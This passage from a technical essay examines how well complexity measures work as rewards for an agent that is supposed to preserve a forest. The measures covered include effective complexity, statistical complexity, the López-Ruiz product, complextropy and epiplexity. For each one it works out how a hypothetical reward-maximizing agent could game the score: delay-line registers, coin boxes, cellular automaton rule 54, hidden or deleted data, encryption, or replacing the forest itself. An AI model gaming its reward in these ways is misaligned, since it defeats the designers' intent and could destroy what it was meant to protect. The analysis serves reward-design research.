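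If the list of constraints fixes every bit, the only permitted theory gives the file a probability of 1, and effective complexity equals K, which is 300,000 bits for the forest and 1,000,000 for the coin file. The choice of constraints can therefore put the forest's score almost anywhere between zero and 300,000 bits. According to *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019), the measure depends on "the eye of the beholder", and Gell-Mann and Lloyd accepted this. This dependence may be harmless for a physicist describing a gas, since temperature and energy are obvious choices. It matters much more when the constraints are chosen by an agent that earns a reward for a high score.

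### Is there a right set of regularities?

The philosopher James McAllister argued in 2003 that an object has no unique set of relevant regularities, and therefore no unique effective complexity. He concluded that K is the better measure of information content. Céspedes and Fuentes (2020), in *Effective Complexity*, accept that the value is not unique, but reply that defining the context appropriately could in principle make it so. This is reasonable for scientists who agree on what they are studying, but it helps the designers less, because defining the context for a forest means deciding what is worth keeping about it.

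In *Two Problems for Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) criticize the whole family of measures on technical grounds and doubt that anyone can separate structure from noise objectively. The first problem they identify affects versions that measure a model by its index number in the reference machine's list of programs. In their talk *The problem of Sophistication*, they describe a valid machine that numbers programs so wastefully that a 400-bit model would need more storage than the observable universe contains. Effective complexity avoids this problem because it measures each model by its Kolmogorov complexity, K.

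The second problem does affect effective complexity. Switching to another reference machine changes the K of every model by a limited amount, but the tolerance is a sharp cut-off, so a small change can determine whether a model qualifies. The next model that qualifies may be vastly larger or smaller. Bloem and colleagues prove that for any fixed tolerance, there is a machine on which the only theories that qualify are those that give a single string a probability of 1. On that machine, sophistication equals K, so noise again scores highest.

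This is consistent with the theorem that noise scores about log₂ n, because the theorem holds only for a tolerance of at least r + c, and c depends on the machine and is larger on the perverse one. Bloem and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that there is no obvious way to choose the tolerance for a given machine. A designer who picked an ordinary compact machine and a tolerance of a few thousand bits would probably avoid their example, but nobody could verify this by computing the scores.

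*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) defends the approach as robust. One can look for the model with the shortest total description, the smallest set that contains the string, or the set in which the string is most typical. Plotted against the complexity of the model, all three criteria carry the same information, to within logarithmic terms. But this robustness applies to the whole curve, and a reward must be a single number. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that a number read off the curve can jump when the tolerance changes by only a constant.

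A variant called coarse sophistication removes the jumps by adding the tolerance to the score as a penalty instead of fixing it in advance. Ay and colleagues do the same for effective complexity. The highest possible score for a million-bit file falls to about 500,000, and typical outputs of stationary processes still score low relative to their length. The change makes the measure more stable but no better at detecting the structure of a forest.

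Bloem and colleagues also prove a counterpart to the theorem on depth. If sophistication is defined using only programs that always halt, then on some machines it stays below one fixed bound for every string whose depth is not astronomical. They note that if a random process had the collected works of Shakespeare built into its rules, all of Shakespeare would count as noise.

Their less technical argument concerns a digital image of Monet's *Impression, Sunrise*. One could model the file as a compressible object, an image, a painting, a Monet, or this particular Monet. These models may all describe the file about equally briefly, and nothing in it determines which is right. They suggest that choosing would take further assumptions or a second sample from the same source. Okamoto's *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2019) avoids the choice by measuring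 the complexity of a source instead of a string, but it takes the source as given and leaves open how to find it. The forest file is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be a sample of woodland, of oak woodland, or of this one valley. An agent that replaced the valley's trees with a plantation would preserve the structure under the first description and perhaps the second.

Bloem and colleagues keep the part of the theory that compares models by the length of their descriptions, which can rule out bad models, such as the claim that the Monet file is a jazz recording. If a model is correct, the probability that the data have a description more than k bits shorter than the model implies is below 2⁻ᵏ. Designers with a good statistical model of forests could use this test to reject plain noise, since the model would assign it far more bits than quoting it directly would take. But most models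 that can assign probabilities to surveys can also generate them. An agent with access to the model could draw a random survey from it, and that survey would almost certainly pass the test even though no such forest had ever existed.

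## Statistical complexity: counting what a predictor must remember

Anyone who uses effective complexity has to decide which regularities count. Statistical complexity, which the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, avoids this decision by measuring how many bits of information about the past an optimal predictor of a process must store. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) write, "to model coin-tossing, toss a coin." Coin tosses score zero because remembering earlier tosses does not help anyone predict the next one.

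### Causal states

A process here is a source that emits an endless sequence of symbols, with statistics that stay the same over time. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probability to every possible future:

P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2)

A predictor needs to remember only which causal state the process is in, since knowing more about the past would not change any forecast. If the process spends a fraction πᵢ of its time in state i, its statistical complexity is the entropy of the states:

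C = −Σ πᵢ log₂ πᵢ

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no equally accurate predictor needs less memory than this one, and that any that needs equally little is the same predictor with its states relabelled. The process therefore determines the model. The method is still in use. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) applies it to the waiting times between bursts of radio waves from space.

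For a fair coin, every sequence of past flips gives the same forecast, so there is one causal state and the statistical complexity is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A biased coin also scores 0.

*Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024) notes that a sequence repeating every p steps has exactly p causal states, one for each position in the cycle. The process spends equal time in each state, so its statistical complexity is log₂ p bits. An endless string of zeros has a period of 1, so its statistical complexity is 0.

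The even process produces runs of 1s that always have an even length, with 0s in between. It has two states. In state A it tosses a fair coin, and either emits a 0 and stays in A or emits a 1 and moves to B. In state B it always emits a 1 and returns to A. Since half of all visits to A lead to B, the process spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B, and

C = −⅔ log₂ ⅔ − ⅓ log₂ ⅓ = 0.918 bits.

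Its entropy rate, the average amount of new information per symbol, is ⅔ bit, because each symbol carries one bit in state A and none in state B. The predictor only has to remember whether the current run of 1s has an odd or even length. But no fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to tell, because a run can be longer than any window.

The entropy rate alone does not determine statistical complexity. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes a source that emits two fair coin tosses and then a third symbol, which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. This source also has an entropy rate of ⅔ bit, but its statistical complexity is 2.25 bits.

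### The six files as processes

Like entropy, statistical complexity is a property of a source, not of a file. The coin file could come from a fair coin, which scores 0, or from a machine that repeats the same million bits forever, which scores log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.9. The obvious choice is to score the mechanism that made the file, if anyone knows it.

The generator file then has a high score. If a source picks a 256-bit seed once and runs forever, a predictor with unlimited computing power can work out the seed from the past, and must then remember both the seed and the current position in the stream. A cipher that encrypts successive numbers in 128-bit blocks repeats after 2¹²⁸ blocks, or 2¹³⁵ bits, so the position takes 135 bits. The score is therefore 256 + 135 = 391 bits, which corresponds to 2³⁹¹ causal states.

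The hash chain also repeats eventually, and it has no random seed. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the chain scores about 130 bits. The encrypted forest scores up to 391 bits more than the unencrypted forest, because a predictor has to keep track of the cipher as well as the trees. A forest encrypted with a one-time pad scores 0, like any other record of coin tosses.

### A register full of coin tosses

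A delay line is a simple way to make statistical complexity as high as one likes. It has n memory cells, which hold its last n bits of output. At each step, it reads the bit from n steps ago, flips that bit with probability 0.1, and outputs the result.

Suppose that two pasts differ somewhere in their last n bits, one having a 1 where the other has a 0. When the device copies that position, it will emit a 1 with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The two pasts give different forecasts, so they are different causal states. Pasts with the same last n bits give identical forecasts, because the device uses nothing older. There are therefore exactly 2ⁿ causal states. The flips treat 0 and 1 alike, so all 2ⁿ are equally common in the long run, and

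C = log₂ 2ⁿ = n bits.

A register of 1,000 cells scores 1,000 bits. It takes up 125 bytes of memory, and an ordinary processor can produce a million bits of its output in milliseconds. A register that filled a gigabyte of memory would score eight billion bits. Unless the forest's score is infinite, an agent can exceed it by adding cells.

The score is correct by its own definition, since a predictor does have to remember 1,000 bits. But these bits are just past coin tosses, and the rule for using them fits into a line or two of code. Statistical complexity counts the contents of the memory and ignores the length of the rule. Effective complexity roughly measures the length of the rule instead, so it would give the delay line a few hundred bits at most.

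Without the flips, the register would repeat the same 1,000 bits forever and score at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. At a flip probability of 0.5, the output would be coin tosses and score 0. At any probability between 0 and 0.5, the score is the full 1,000 bits, even at 0.4999, where the output is very hard to tell from coin tosses. The even process has a similar jump. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) gives a formula by which its score approaches one bit as 0s become rarer in state A, though a process that emits only 1s scores 0.

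Designers could try to avoid these jumps by using excess entropy, the amount of information that the past and the future share. Excess entropy is never larger than statistical complexity. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (Crutchfield, 2025) calls the difference between them crypticity, which is not the same as Bennett's notion of a cryptic object. For the delay line, excess entropy is n times one minus the entropy of the flips. With 1,000 cells and a flip probability of 0.4999, it is 0.00003 bits, which seems right. But it rises to 531 bits at a flip probability of 0.1 and 919 bits at 0.01, so the agent can raise its score just by making fewer flips.

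Crutchfield's main result is that a source that chooses one of several simple processes at the start and then sticks to it is typically much more complex than those processes, sometimes infinitely so. The extra complexity lies in temporary states, which a predictor passes through while working out which process is running. For example, telling two biased coins apart takes an unlimited number of these states. The standard score weights each state by how often it occurs in the long run, so the temporary ones add nothing, and an even choice between two coins scores just one bit. A reward that counted the temporary states would be even easier to fake, because a single hidden choice would be enough.

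### Two coins with an infinite score

A device with only two internal states can have infinite statistical complexity. One example is a device that holds two biased coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. It tosses one coin repeatedly, and after each toss it switches to the other with probability 0.1. Someone who sees only the results never knows for certain which coin is in use and can at best keep updating a probability.

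With these numbers, every past leads to a different probability. The probability that the next toss uses the heads-heavy coin is always above one half after heads and below one half after tails, so one can tell the last result from the current value. Knowing that result, one can work out the previous value, then the result before that, and so on. An optimal predictor must therefore keep track of the entire past, and its memory grows without limit.

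Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) show in *Divergent Predictive States* that this is typical of sources with hidden states, even small ones. They say such processes occur in many natural phenomena, including earthquakes and the firing of neurons. A forest may well have an infinite score too, and would then tie with the box of coins.

A process can have infinitely many causal states and still have a finite score. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives an example with three hidden states in which the predictor has to count the 0s since the last 1. The count has no upper limit, but long runs of 0s are so rare that the score is only about 2.7 bits.

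For sources with an infinite score, Jurgens and Crutchfield propose measuring how fast the memory grows as the predictor stores its probabilities more precisely. This rate, which they call the statistical complexity dimension, is at most N − 1 for a source with N hidden states, so the two coins can score at most 1. The scores are finite and can be compared, but the agent can raise the limit by putting more coins in the box. Excess entropy works better against this fake. It is at most one bit for the two coins, since the past affects the future only through which coin is in use.

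### Estimating causal states from data

Designers who do not know the mechanism have to estimate the causal states from a record of its output. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* presents CSSR, a method for doing this. CSSR starts by assuming that the symbols are independent, which means a single state and a score of 0. It then examines longer and longer histories, and adds a state only if a statistical test shows that the odds for the next symbol after some history differ from those in every existing state.

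The paper demonstrates this on 10,000 symbols from the even process. Overall, 66.9 percent of the symbols were 1s, but the share was 50.0 percent after a 0 and 75.2 percent after a 1, so the algorithm separated the two cases. After a 0 followed by a 1, the next symbol was a 1 in all 1,655 cases. Using histories of up to three symbols, CSSR recovered both states and estimated the fair coin's two probabilities in state A as 0.497 and 0.503.

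The same method, CSSR, finds only one state in the generator file and so gives it a score of 0, though an unlimited predictor would need 2³⁹¹ states. CSSR uses only quick tests, and no quick test can tell a secure generator's output from coin tosses. It also finds one state in the encrypted forest. This limitation helps the designers, because an agent that encrypted the forest would lose its reward.

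But the estimator also misses regularities that span long distances. There are 2ᴸ possible histories of length L, and a record of N bits is too short to give reliable odds for all of them once L exceeds log₂ N divided by the entropy rate. Shalizi and Shalizi explain in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* that the true states can't be recovered from too little data. *Topological phase transition in chaotic optomechanical systems* (2026) describes the usual practice of lengthening the history until the score settles, while staying below log₂ N. For a million bits, that limit is about 20 steps. The thousand-cell delay line then scores 0, because the last 20 bits don't help predict the next one.

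This could hide much of the forest's structure as well. Suppose the survey is a picture with 1,000 rows of 1,000 bits, stored row by row. A bit comes 1,000 places after the one directly above it, so an estimator that looks back 20 steps would miss every vertical pattern. Any other storage order would still leave some neighbouring bits far apart.

An agent facing such an estimator would use a shorter register. The best length depends on how the estimator chooses its history length. *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity* (2025) uses the Bayesian information criterion, which accepts a longer history only if the better fit outweighs a penalty for each added parameter. For a million bits, the penalty is ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 per parameter, and a register of n cells needs 2ⁿ parameters, one for each history. Learning the copying rule improves the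 fit by

2 × 1,000,000 × 0.531 × ln 2 ≈ 736,000.

The penalty is about 453,000 with 15 cells, low enough for the longer history to meet the criterion, but about 905,000 with 16 cells, which is too high. The agent's best choice at this flip probability is therefore a 15-cell register, which takes up less than two bytes and scores about 15 bits.

No million-bit file could score much higher with this estimator. Even perfect prediction would improve the fit by only 1,386,000, which is enough to justify about 100,000 histories. The score therefore cannot exceed 17 bits, and the same limit applies to the forest. The limit rises by roughly one bit each time the record doubles, so an agent that controls the sensors could lengthen the record and add a cell to the register.

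| Source | True score | Estimate from a million bits |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | 0 | 0 |
| Generator | 391 bits | 0 |
| Hash | about 130 bits | 0 |
| Forest | unknown, possibly infinite | at most 17 bits |
| Encrypted | up to 391 bits more than the forest | 0 |
| Delay line, 1,000 cells | 1,000 bits | 0 |
| Delay line, 15 cells | 15 bits | about 15 bits |

Estimation errors can also give noise a positive score. If CSSR examines all histories of up to 15 bits, it runs about 65,000 tests. With a false alarm rate of one percent, it would find about 650 chance differences in the coin file and could build extra states from them. Shalizi and Shalizi show that such errors vanish as the record grows, provided the process has finitely many states and the history is long enough to identify them. But with a fixed amount of data, an agent that could influence the maximum history length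 might raise it until coin tosses scored well.

Strelioff and Crutchfield (2013), in *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes*, deal with the uncertainty differently, by comparing the data with a library of small machines and calculating how probable each one is. They warn that structure and randomness can be mistaken for each other when data is limited. A 20-symbol example in their paper fits eight different machines with one or two states. Averaging over the candidates makes a chance pattern less likely to dominate the score. But the 36,660 machines in their library have at most five states, which limits any score to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, a maximum an agent could reach by repeating the sequence 10000 forever.

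### Multiplying disorder by distance from uniformity

Other researchers have looked for a simpler formula that gives zero for both perfect order and perfect disorder. In 1995, López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet proposed multiplying entropy by what they call disequilibrium, a measure of how far the probabilities are from being equal:

C = H × D, where D = Σ (pᵢ − 1/N)²

and N is the number of possible outcomes. In *A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, they use a crystal and an ideal gas as the two extremes. The crystal scores close to zero because it has hardly any entropy, and the gas scores zero because all its arrangements are equally likely.

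Feldman and Crutchfield criticized this product in *Measures of Statistical Complexity* in 1998. They first consider a set of independent biased coins, which they think should score zero because the coins are unrelated. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, the formula gives 0.15 for one coin, 0.60 for three and 0.81 for six, but almost nothing for a hundred. They also prove that the score vanishes in long sequences from a large class of processes with finite memory, however structured those processes are.

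They then try to repair the formula by replacing D with a measure of distance that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Divided by the square of the length, the new score approaches

h (1 − h),

where h is the entropy rate of a binary source. This depends on nothing but randomness. The even process and the source with two tosses and a comparison both score 2/9, although one needs more than twice as much memory to predict as the other. Every periodic sequence scores zero, whether it repeats after one step or after 1,729.

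The repaired score is highest at h = ½, where it equals 0.25. A coin that lands heads 11 percent of the time has almost exactly that entropy rate. If the forest has an entropy rate of 0.3, in line with its K of 300,000 bits, it scores 0.21. An agent could therefore raise its reward by 19 percent by replacing the forest with tosses of the biased coin.

The original formula is no harder to fake. Feldman and Crutchfield cite Anteneodo and Plastino's calculation of the probabilities that maximize it. When the number of possible outcomes is very large, the score is highest if one outcome has a probability of ⅔ and all the others are equally likely. An agent could reach this maximum, which no forest could exceed, by showing the sensors a blank picture two thirds of the time and static the rest.

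In *Comment on "Simple Measure for Complexity"*, Crutchfield, Feldman and Shalizi make a similar objection to a related formula by Shiner, Davison and Landsberg. They argue that a quantity can be low at both extremes without measuring complexity.

Supporters of the 1995 formula have a partial answer. *A Statistical Measure of Complexity* notes that distributions with the same entropy can have different scores, so the criticism that the formula measures only randomness applies to the repaired version, not the original. *Features of the Extension of a Statistical Measure of Complexity* adds that the original detects a transition to chaos in the logistic map, a simple equation that physicists use to study chaos. That may be enough for physics, since the logistic map behaves the same whatever its score, but an agent can adjust its coins to maximize the product.

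## Measures for observers with limited computing power

Effective complexity is very low for a forest, and statistical complexity is 391 bits for the generator file. Both results assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Several later measures limit the observer's computing time and count only the structure the observer can use within that time.

### Complextropy and the coffee automaton

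Aaronson proposed one such measure, complextropy, in his blog post on milk and coffee. Like sophistication, it describes a string x by a set of which x is a typical member, but it also limits how long programs can run. Complextropy is the length of the shortest program that quickly produces random members of the set, where "quickly" might mean within n log n steps for an n-bit string. The string x counts as typical if the shortest quick program that prints it, even with access to random members of the set, is about as long as the number of bits needed to specify x's position in the set.

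With so few steps, a program can't simulate the stirring of the cup from the start, so it has to describe the tendrils of milk. But the limits restrict how long a program can run, not how hard it is to find. A short, quick program that contains the seed can print the generator file, so the file isn't a typical million-bit string. It is a typical output of its generator, so its complextropy is roughly the length of the generator's code.

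Nobody knows an efficient way to estimate such quantities. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette therefore tested a cruder score on a simulated cup, a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In one version, the interacting model, each cell holds one particle, and each step swaps one pair of neighbouring cream and coffee particles. In the other, the non-interacting model, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and each moves to a random neighbouring cell at every step.

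To measure the cup's complexity, they blurred its image by replacing each cell with the average of the square around it. They then sorted the averages into three shades (mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream) and compressed the result with gzip. They call the compressed size "apparent complexity". Apparent complexity rose and then fell in both models, while the compressed size of the unblurred image, their estimate of entropy, increased. The peak in apparent complexity grew in proportion to the grid's side length, and the time to reach it grew in proportion to the number of cells.

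Some of the rise was an artefact of the scoring. When cream spreads smoothly, the shade changes gradually from top to bottom, so some row lies on the border between two shades. Tiny fluctuations put some of its cells in one shade and some in the other, and this speckle makes the gzip file larger. The researchers corrected for this by using seven shades and changing any cell within one shade of its row's most common shade to match it. After the correction, the rise disappeared in the non-interacting model but remained in the interacting one.

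They also proved that the non-interacting cup never becomes complex. Its particles move independently and every column starts out the same, so the expected amount of cream in a square depends only on the square's height and the time. If the squares are large enough, the actual amount practically never differs from this by more than one shade. A short program can then calculate the corrected image from the grid's side n and the number of steps t, so the image has a K of at most

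log₂ n + log₂ t + a constant.

For a grid with 1,000 cells on each side after a million steps, this is 30 bits plus the constant. There is no comparable proof that the interacting cup is highly complex, and a better compressor might still lower its peak.

If apparent complexity were used as a reward, noise and ciphertext would earn almost nothing, because blurring turns both into an even grey. But Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette themselves point out that high-scoring images are easy to generate. Patchy noise, which beat the forest when effective complexity counted only shades, also scores high here. The correction doesn't prevent this, because it changes only cells one shade away from the rest of their row. An agent could toss a coin for each patch, fill it with pure coffee or pure cream, and score about one bit per patch.

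### Okamoto's circuits

The cryptographer Okamoto limits computation by replacing programs with circuits. His measure, first published in 2016, is the length of the shortest description of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that imitates a source to within a chosen precision. The circuit runs in steps, has a memory and receives random bits that don't count towards the score. A circuit that just passes those bits on is tiny, so a source of million-bit coin records scores about 20 bits plus a small constant. If the source always emits the same coin record, however, the circuit has to store it, and by the counting argument the score is almost certainly about a million bits. Unlike K, the score is computable, because every such circuit finishes and a program can check them all in order of size, though the search would be impractical. Okamoto also suggests a variant that accepts any imitation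 that a chosen class of tests fails to distinguish from the original. If the tests are quick, a pseudorandom generator with a random seed scores as low as coin tosses.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") in January 2026, as a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. A model here is a program P that can do two things within T steps: draw random samples, and calculate the probability P(x) of any given string x. For a source X, the best model P* is the one that minimizes

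|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode an output of the source with the program's help. Finzi and colleagues call the two parts of the minimum epiplexity and time-bounded entropy:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

Suppose the forest file is one of many surveys of similar forests, and the best model that runs within the time limit is the botanist's, with 40,000 bits of growth rules and 260,000 bits for accidents. The epiplexity is then 40,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 260,000 bits. For coin tosses, the best model gives all files the same probability. The epiplexity is the length of its program, perhaps 100 bits, and the time-bounded entropy is a million bits.

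The model has to calculate probabilities because a time limit alone is not enough. Finzi and colleagues show that if the only change to the definition of sophistication is a time limit on K, every string gets the same tiny score. The theory that gave the forest a low effective complexity, "the output of some program that halts in time", then fits every string. Sampling from this theory is easy, since one can pick a random program and run it. But calculating the probability of a given file requires finding the programs that print it, and no known method does that quickly.

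### Why encryption lowers the score

Let ε be the largest advantage that any quick test has in telling a generator's output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the seed is random and T is a polynomial,

n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where n is the length of the output and c is a constant. For a secure generator nε is negligible, so the output counts as almost pure noise, even though its source has an entropy of only 256 bits.

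The proof turns any model into a test. For a given t, the test checks whether the model gives a file a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), which would save t bits compared with quoting the file. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(n−t) files pass, and a record of coin tosses passes with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. The generator's output passes with a probability at most ε higher, since otherwise the test would distinguish it from coin tosses. Adding up these bounds over all values of t shows that no model saves more than about 1 + nε bits on average. A program much longer than the uniform model therefore adds more bits than it saves.

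Finzi and colleagues state the theorem for generators, but the proof requires only that no fast test can distinguish the data from coin tosses. The theorem therefore also covers forests encrypted with a fresh random key each time, provided that the ciphertext meets this condition. Encryption lowers the forest's epiplexity from 40,000 bits to about 100, so an agent rewarded for epiplexity would lose almost all of its reward by encrypting the forest. This low score follows from the definition of epiplexity, whereas CSSR gave encrypted forests a low score only because it was too weak an estimator to find the hidden states.

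An agent that encrypts every survey with the same key can get around this. The key is a fixed property of the source, so a program that contains it is a permitted model, however hard it would be to find. The program decrypts the file and applies the botanist's model, for a total of 40,000 + 260,000 + 4,256 = 304,256 bits, far less than a million. The epiplexity is about 44,000 bits, slightly more than without encryption. In practice, an estimator without the key would still find almost no epiplexity.

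For an observer with a minute of computing time per file, the sources score as follows.

| Source | Epiplexity in bits | Time-bounded entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | about 100 | 0 |
| Coin | about 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Generator, random seed | about 100 | about 1,000,000 |
| Hash, random starting value | about 100 | about 1,000,000 |
| Forest | 40,000 | 260,000 |
| Encrypted, new key each time | about 100 | about 1,000,000 |
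| Encrypted, same key each time | about 44,000 | about 260,000 |

These scores apply to sources because Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity for random variables, not for single files. Treating one forest file as a source that always emits that file would give an unreliable score. The botanist's model would need 40,000 bits for the model itself and 260,000 for the remaining detail, while a program that simply prints the file would need about 300,000 bits and nothing more. Because the totals are so close, a difference of a few bits would decide whether the forest scored 40,000 or 300,000. The designers would therefore need many surveys, of different plots or years, and would have to decide which of them come from the same source.

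It is also unclear how high epiplexity can provably go. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. For a million bits, log₂ n is only about 20, and they acknowledge that this is far less structure than some natural data appear to have. The sources in the proof also bear little resemblance to a forest. Each output is a random string followed by a version of it scrambled with a fixed secret key, so the structure a model has to store is that arbitrary key.

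### Estimating epiplexity from loss curves

No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. A network predicts each piece of data before learning from it, and its loss is the number of bits needed to encode that piece. The loss falls as the network learns. The area between the loss curve and its final level is a rough estimate of epiplexity, and the final loss times the amount of data is an estimate of time-bounded entropy.

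For example, suppose the loss on forest surveys falls steadily from 1 to 0.26 bits per bit over the first 108,000 bits, then stays there. The area is ½ × 0.74 × 108,000, or about 40,000 bits. For coin tosses the loss never falls, and for zeros it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases. Schmidhuber's compression progress rewards much the same quantity, the bits an agent saves by learning.

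The area is only a heuristic, partly because it relies on the symmetry of information, which can fail under time limits. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous method, in which a teacher network learns from the real data and generates artificial data to train a student network. Anyone with a record of the artificial data can rebuild the student by repeating its training. The record is short because it needs few bits wherever the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long as estimating from the area and typically gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

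A comparison of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, using the two-network method on billions of tokens of each, found that text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. (A token is the unit that a network predicts, here a character or a pixel.) Over 99 percent of the information in the images was random to the networks. If the same holds for pictures of forests, an agent could raise its epiplexity score by overwriting them with books.

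### Two recipes for a fake

In two of the experiments by Finzi and colleagues, a tiny program fed with coin tosses also produced high-scoring output, without the deliberate structure of a book.

The first uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Given a row of 64 cells, transformers predicted the row 48 steps later. The test data for each rule contained 100 million tokens.

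- Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the row has simply shifted, and the networks learned this quickly. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were both low.
- Rule 30 gives a cell the value 1 if either its left neighbour is 1 or at least one of the other two cells is 1, but not both. The networks made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero.
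- Rule 54 is rule 30 with the cell and its left neighbour swapped. The loss kept falling slowly throughout training. Entropy was moderate and epiplexity was high.

A program of a few hundred bits can therefore use Rule 54 to fake structure. It fills the first row at random, applies the rule and records the result. In the experiment, the program first ran the rule for 1,000 steps to get past the least interesting patterns, but a laptop could still produce all 100 million tokens in seconds. Nobody has measured whether a forest would score higher.

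An observer with enough computing time can expose this fake by simulating the rule with a very short program. The second recipe is to hide part of the input, which can work even if the observer has more time than the agent. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from the network, with h up to five. To predict the later part of the output, the network had to infer the h missing bits from the earlier part. Its loss settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum, but the computing needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as if the network were trying all 2ʰ possibilities. The estimated epiplexity also grew, although the program that made the data needed only one more instruction, to leave out some cells.

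They compare this to a murder mystery. The novelist can choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues.

A milder version of the experiment used random tables giving the probability that each of eight symbols follows another. A program generated a sequence of 512 symbols from each table, and the network received the table and then the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the table was complete or entirely missing. With a partial table, the network had to learn both to read the remaining entries and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence. An agent could therefore raise its score by deleting part of a record.

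Finzi and colleagues conjecture that the size of the generating program puts no limit on the score. More precisely, they think it likely that no constant c satisfies

S_T(G(U)) ≤ |G| + c

for every program G with random input U, even if the observer has more time than G needs. If they are right, an agent doesn't need a long program to get an enormous score. They have not proved this, and the largest epiplexity they have proved for any source is still logarithmic.

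Changing the order of a record can alone raise its epiplexity. The same chess games had a higher epiplexity when each record gave the final position before the moves. With the moves first, a network can compute the position by following them, but with the position first, it has to infer the moves that led to it.

### The observer's budget

As the observer's computing budget grows, epiplexity usually rises and time-bounded entropy falls, because larger networks with more training find more patterns. Finzi and colleagues calculate the size of this effect from scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls with network size and training data. While computing is scarce, the epiplexity of text grows as the budget to the power of 0.19, so a budget ten times larger raises it by about 55 percent.

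As computing power increases, the formula's value levels off at a limit that depends on the size of the data set. For text, doubling the data raises this limit by about 64 percent. An agent that controls the sensors could therefore raise its score by recording more data of the same kind.

A larger budget can also lower the score. In another experiment, networks had to predict rule 54 over 64 steps. Estimated epiplexity rose with the budget, then dropped abruptly when it became worthwhile to have the network write out intermediate rows. The networks that did so had probably learned the rule itself, which is much shorter than a catalogue of the patterns it produces.

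The same could happen to a forest. Finzi and colleagues think that with vastly more computing, much simpler programs might model natural data, for example by simulating the laws of physics. The forest would then score about as low as it does under plain effective complexity. So the designers need a computing limit high enough for the observer to discover how trees grow but too low for it to simulate where they came from. Rule 54 suggests that fakes requiring little computing would also score well within that range. If one stopped scoring well, the agent could run the rule for more steps or hide more cells.

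### Structure that doesn't help

Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity for choosing training data, on the theory that a network can apply the structure it has learned to new tasks. Their chess results partly support this. After further training, the networks that had seen positions before moves were better at judging who was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) tests whether a score for total structure has to predict performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, meaning data unlike the training data. Li trained small transformers on two artificial data sets. Each sequence had a long patterned background and a short ending with two symbols and an answer. In informative sequences, the answer showed whether the two symbols belonged to the same group. Data set A had a rich background,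 but only 10 percent of its sequences were informative. Data set B had a plain background, and 95 percent of its sequences were informative. Li then trained a small classifier to read the answer from each network's internal state and tested it on sequences with an altered background.

A had the higher structure score in all three runs, but B led to better accuracy in two of them, by 25 and 47 percentage points. In the third, A was ahead by less than one point. When Li made informative sequences equally common in both data sets, A still had the higher structure score, but the average difference in accuracy shrank to less than one point.

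This is weak evidence against epiplexity itself, because Li scored each data set by the lowest loss the network reached, not by the area under the loss curve. A file of zeros would get the best possible score under Li's method. But the broader objection doesn't depend on the choice of score, since you can't tell from a total whether the structure is the kind a task needs. Finzi and colleagues agree that epiplexity measures the amount of structural information "irrespective of its content". An agent rewarded for epiplexity would get the same reward for a bit of rule 54's patterns as for a bit of the rules of tree growth.

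## Scoring what survives of the original

Every measure so far returns only an amount, so an agent that cares about nothing else can treat any two objects with equal scores as interchangeable. Suppose the designers had a perfect measure of organized structure, one that gave noise and ciphertext nothing and that no cellular automaton could fool. The agent could still replace the forest with something else that really was as structured. It keeps the forest only if

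score(forest) − cost(forest) ≥ score(substitute) − cost(substitute).

If the forest and its substitute score equally, the agent's choice depends only on what each option requires. Keeping the forest requires protecting it from fire and drought and giving up other uses of the land and timber. Building the substitute requires clearing the site.

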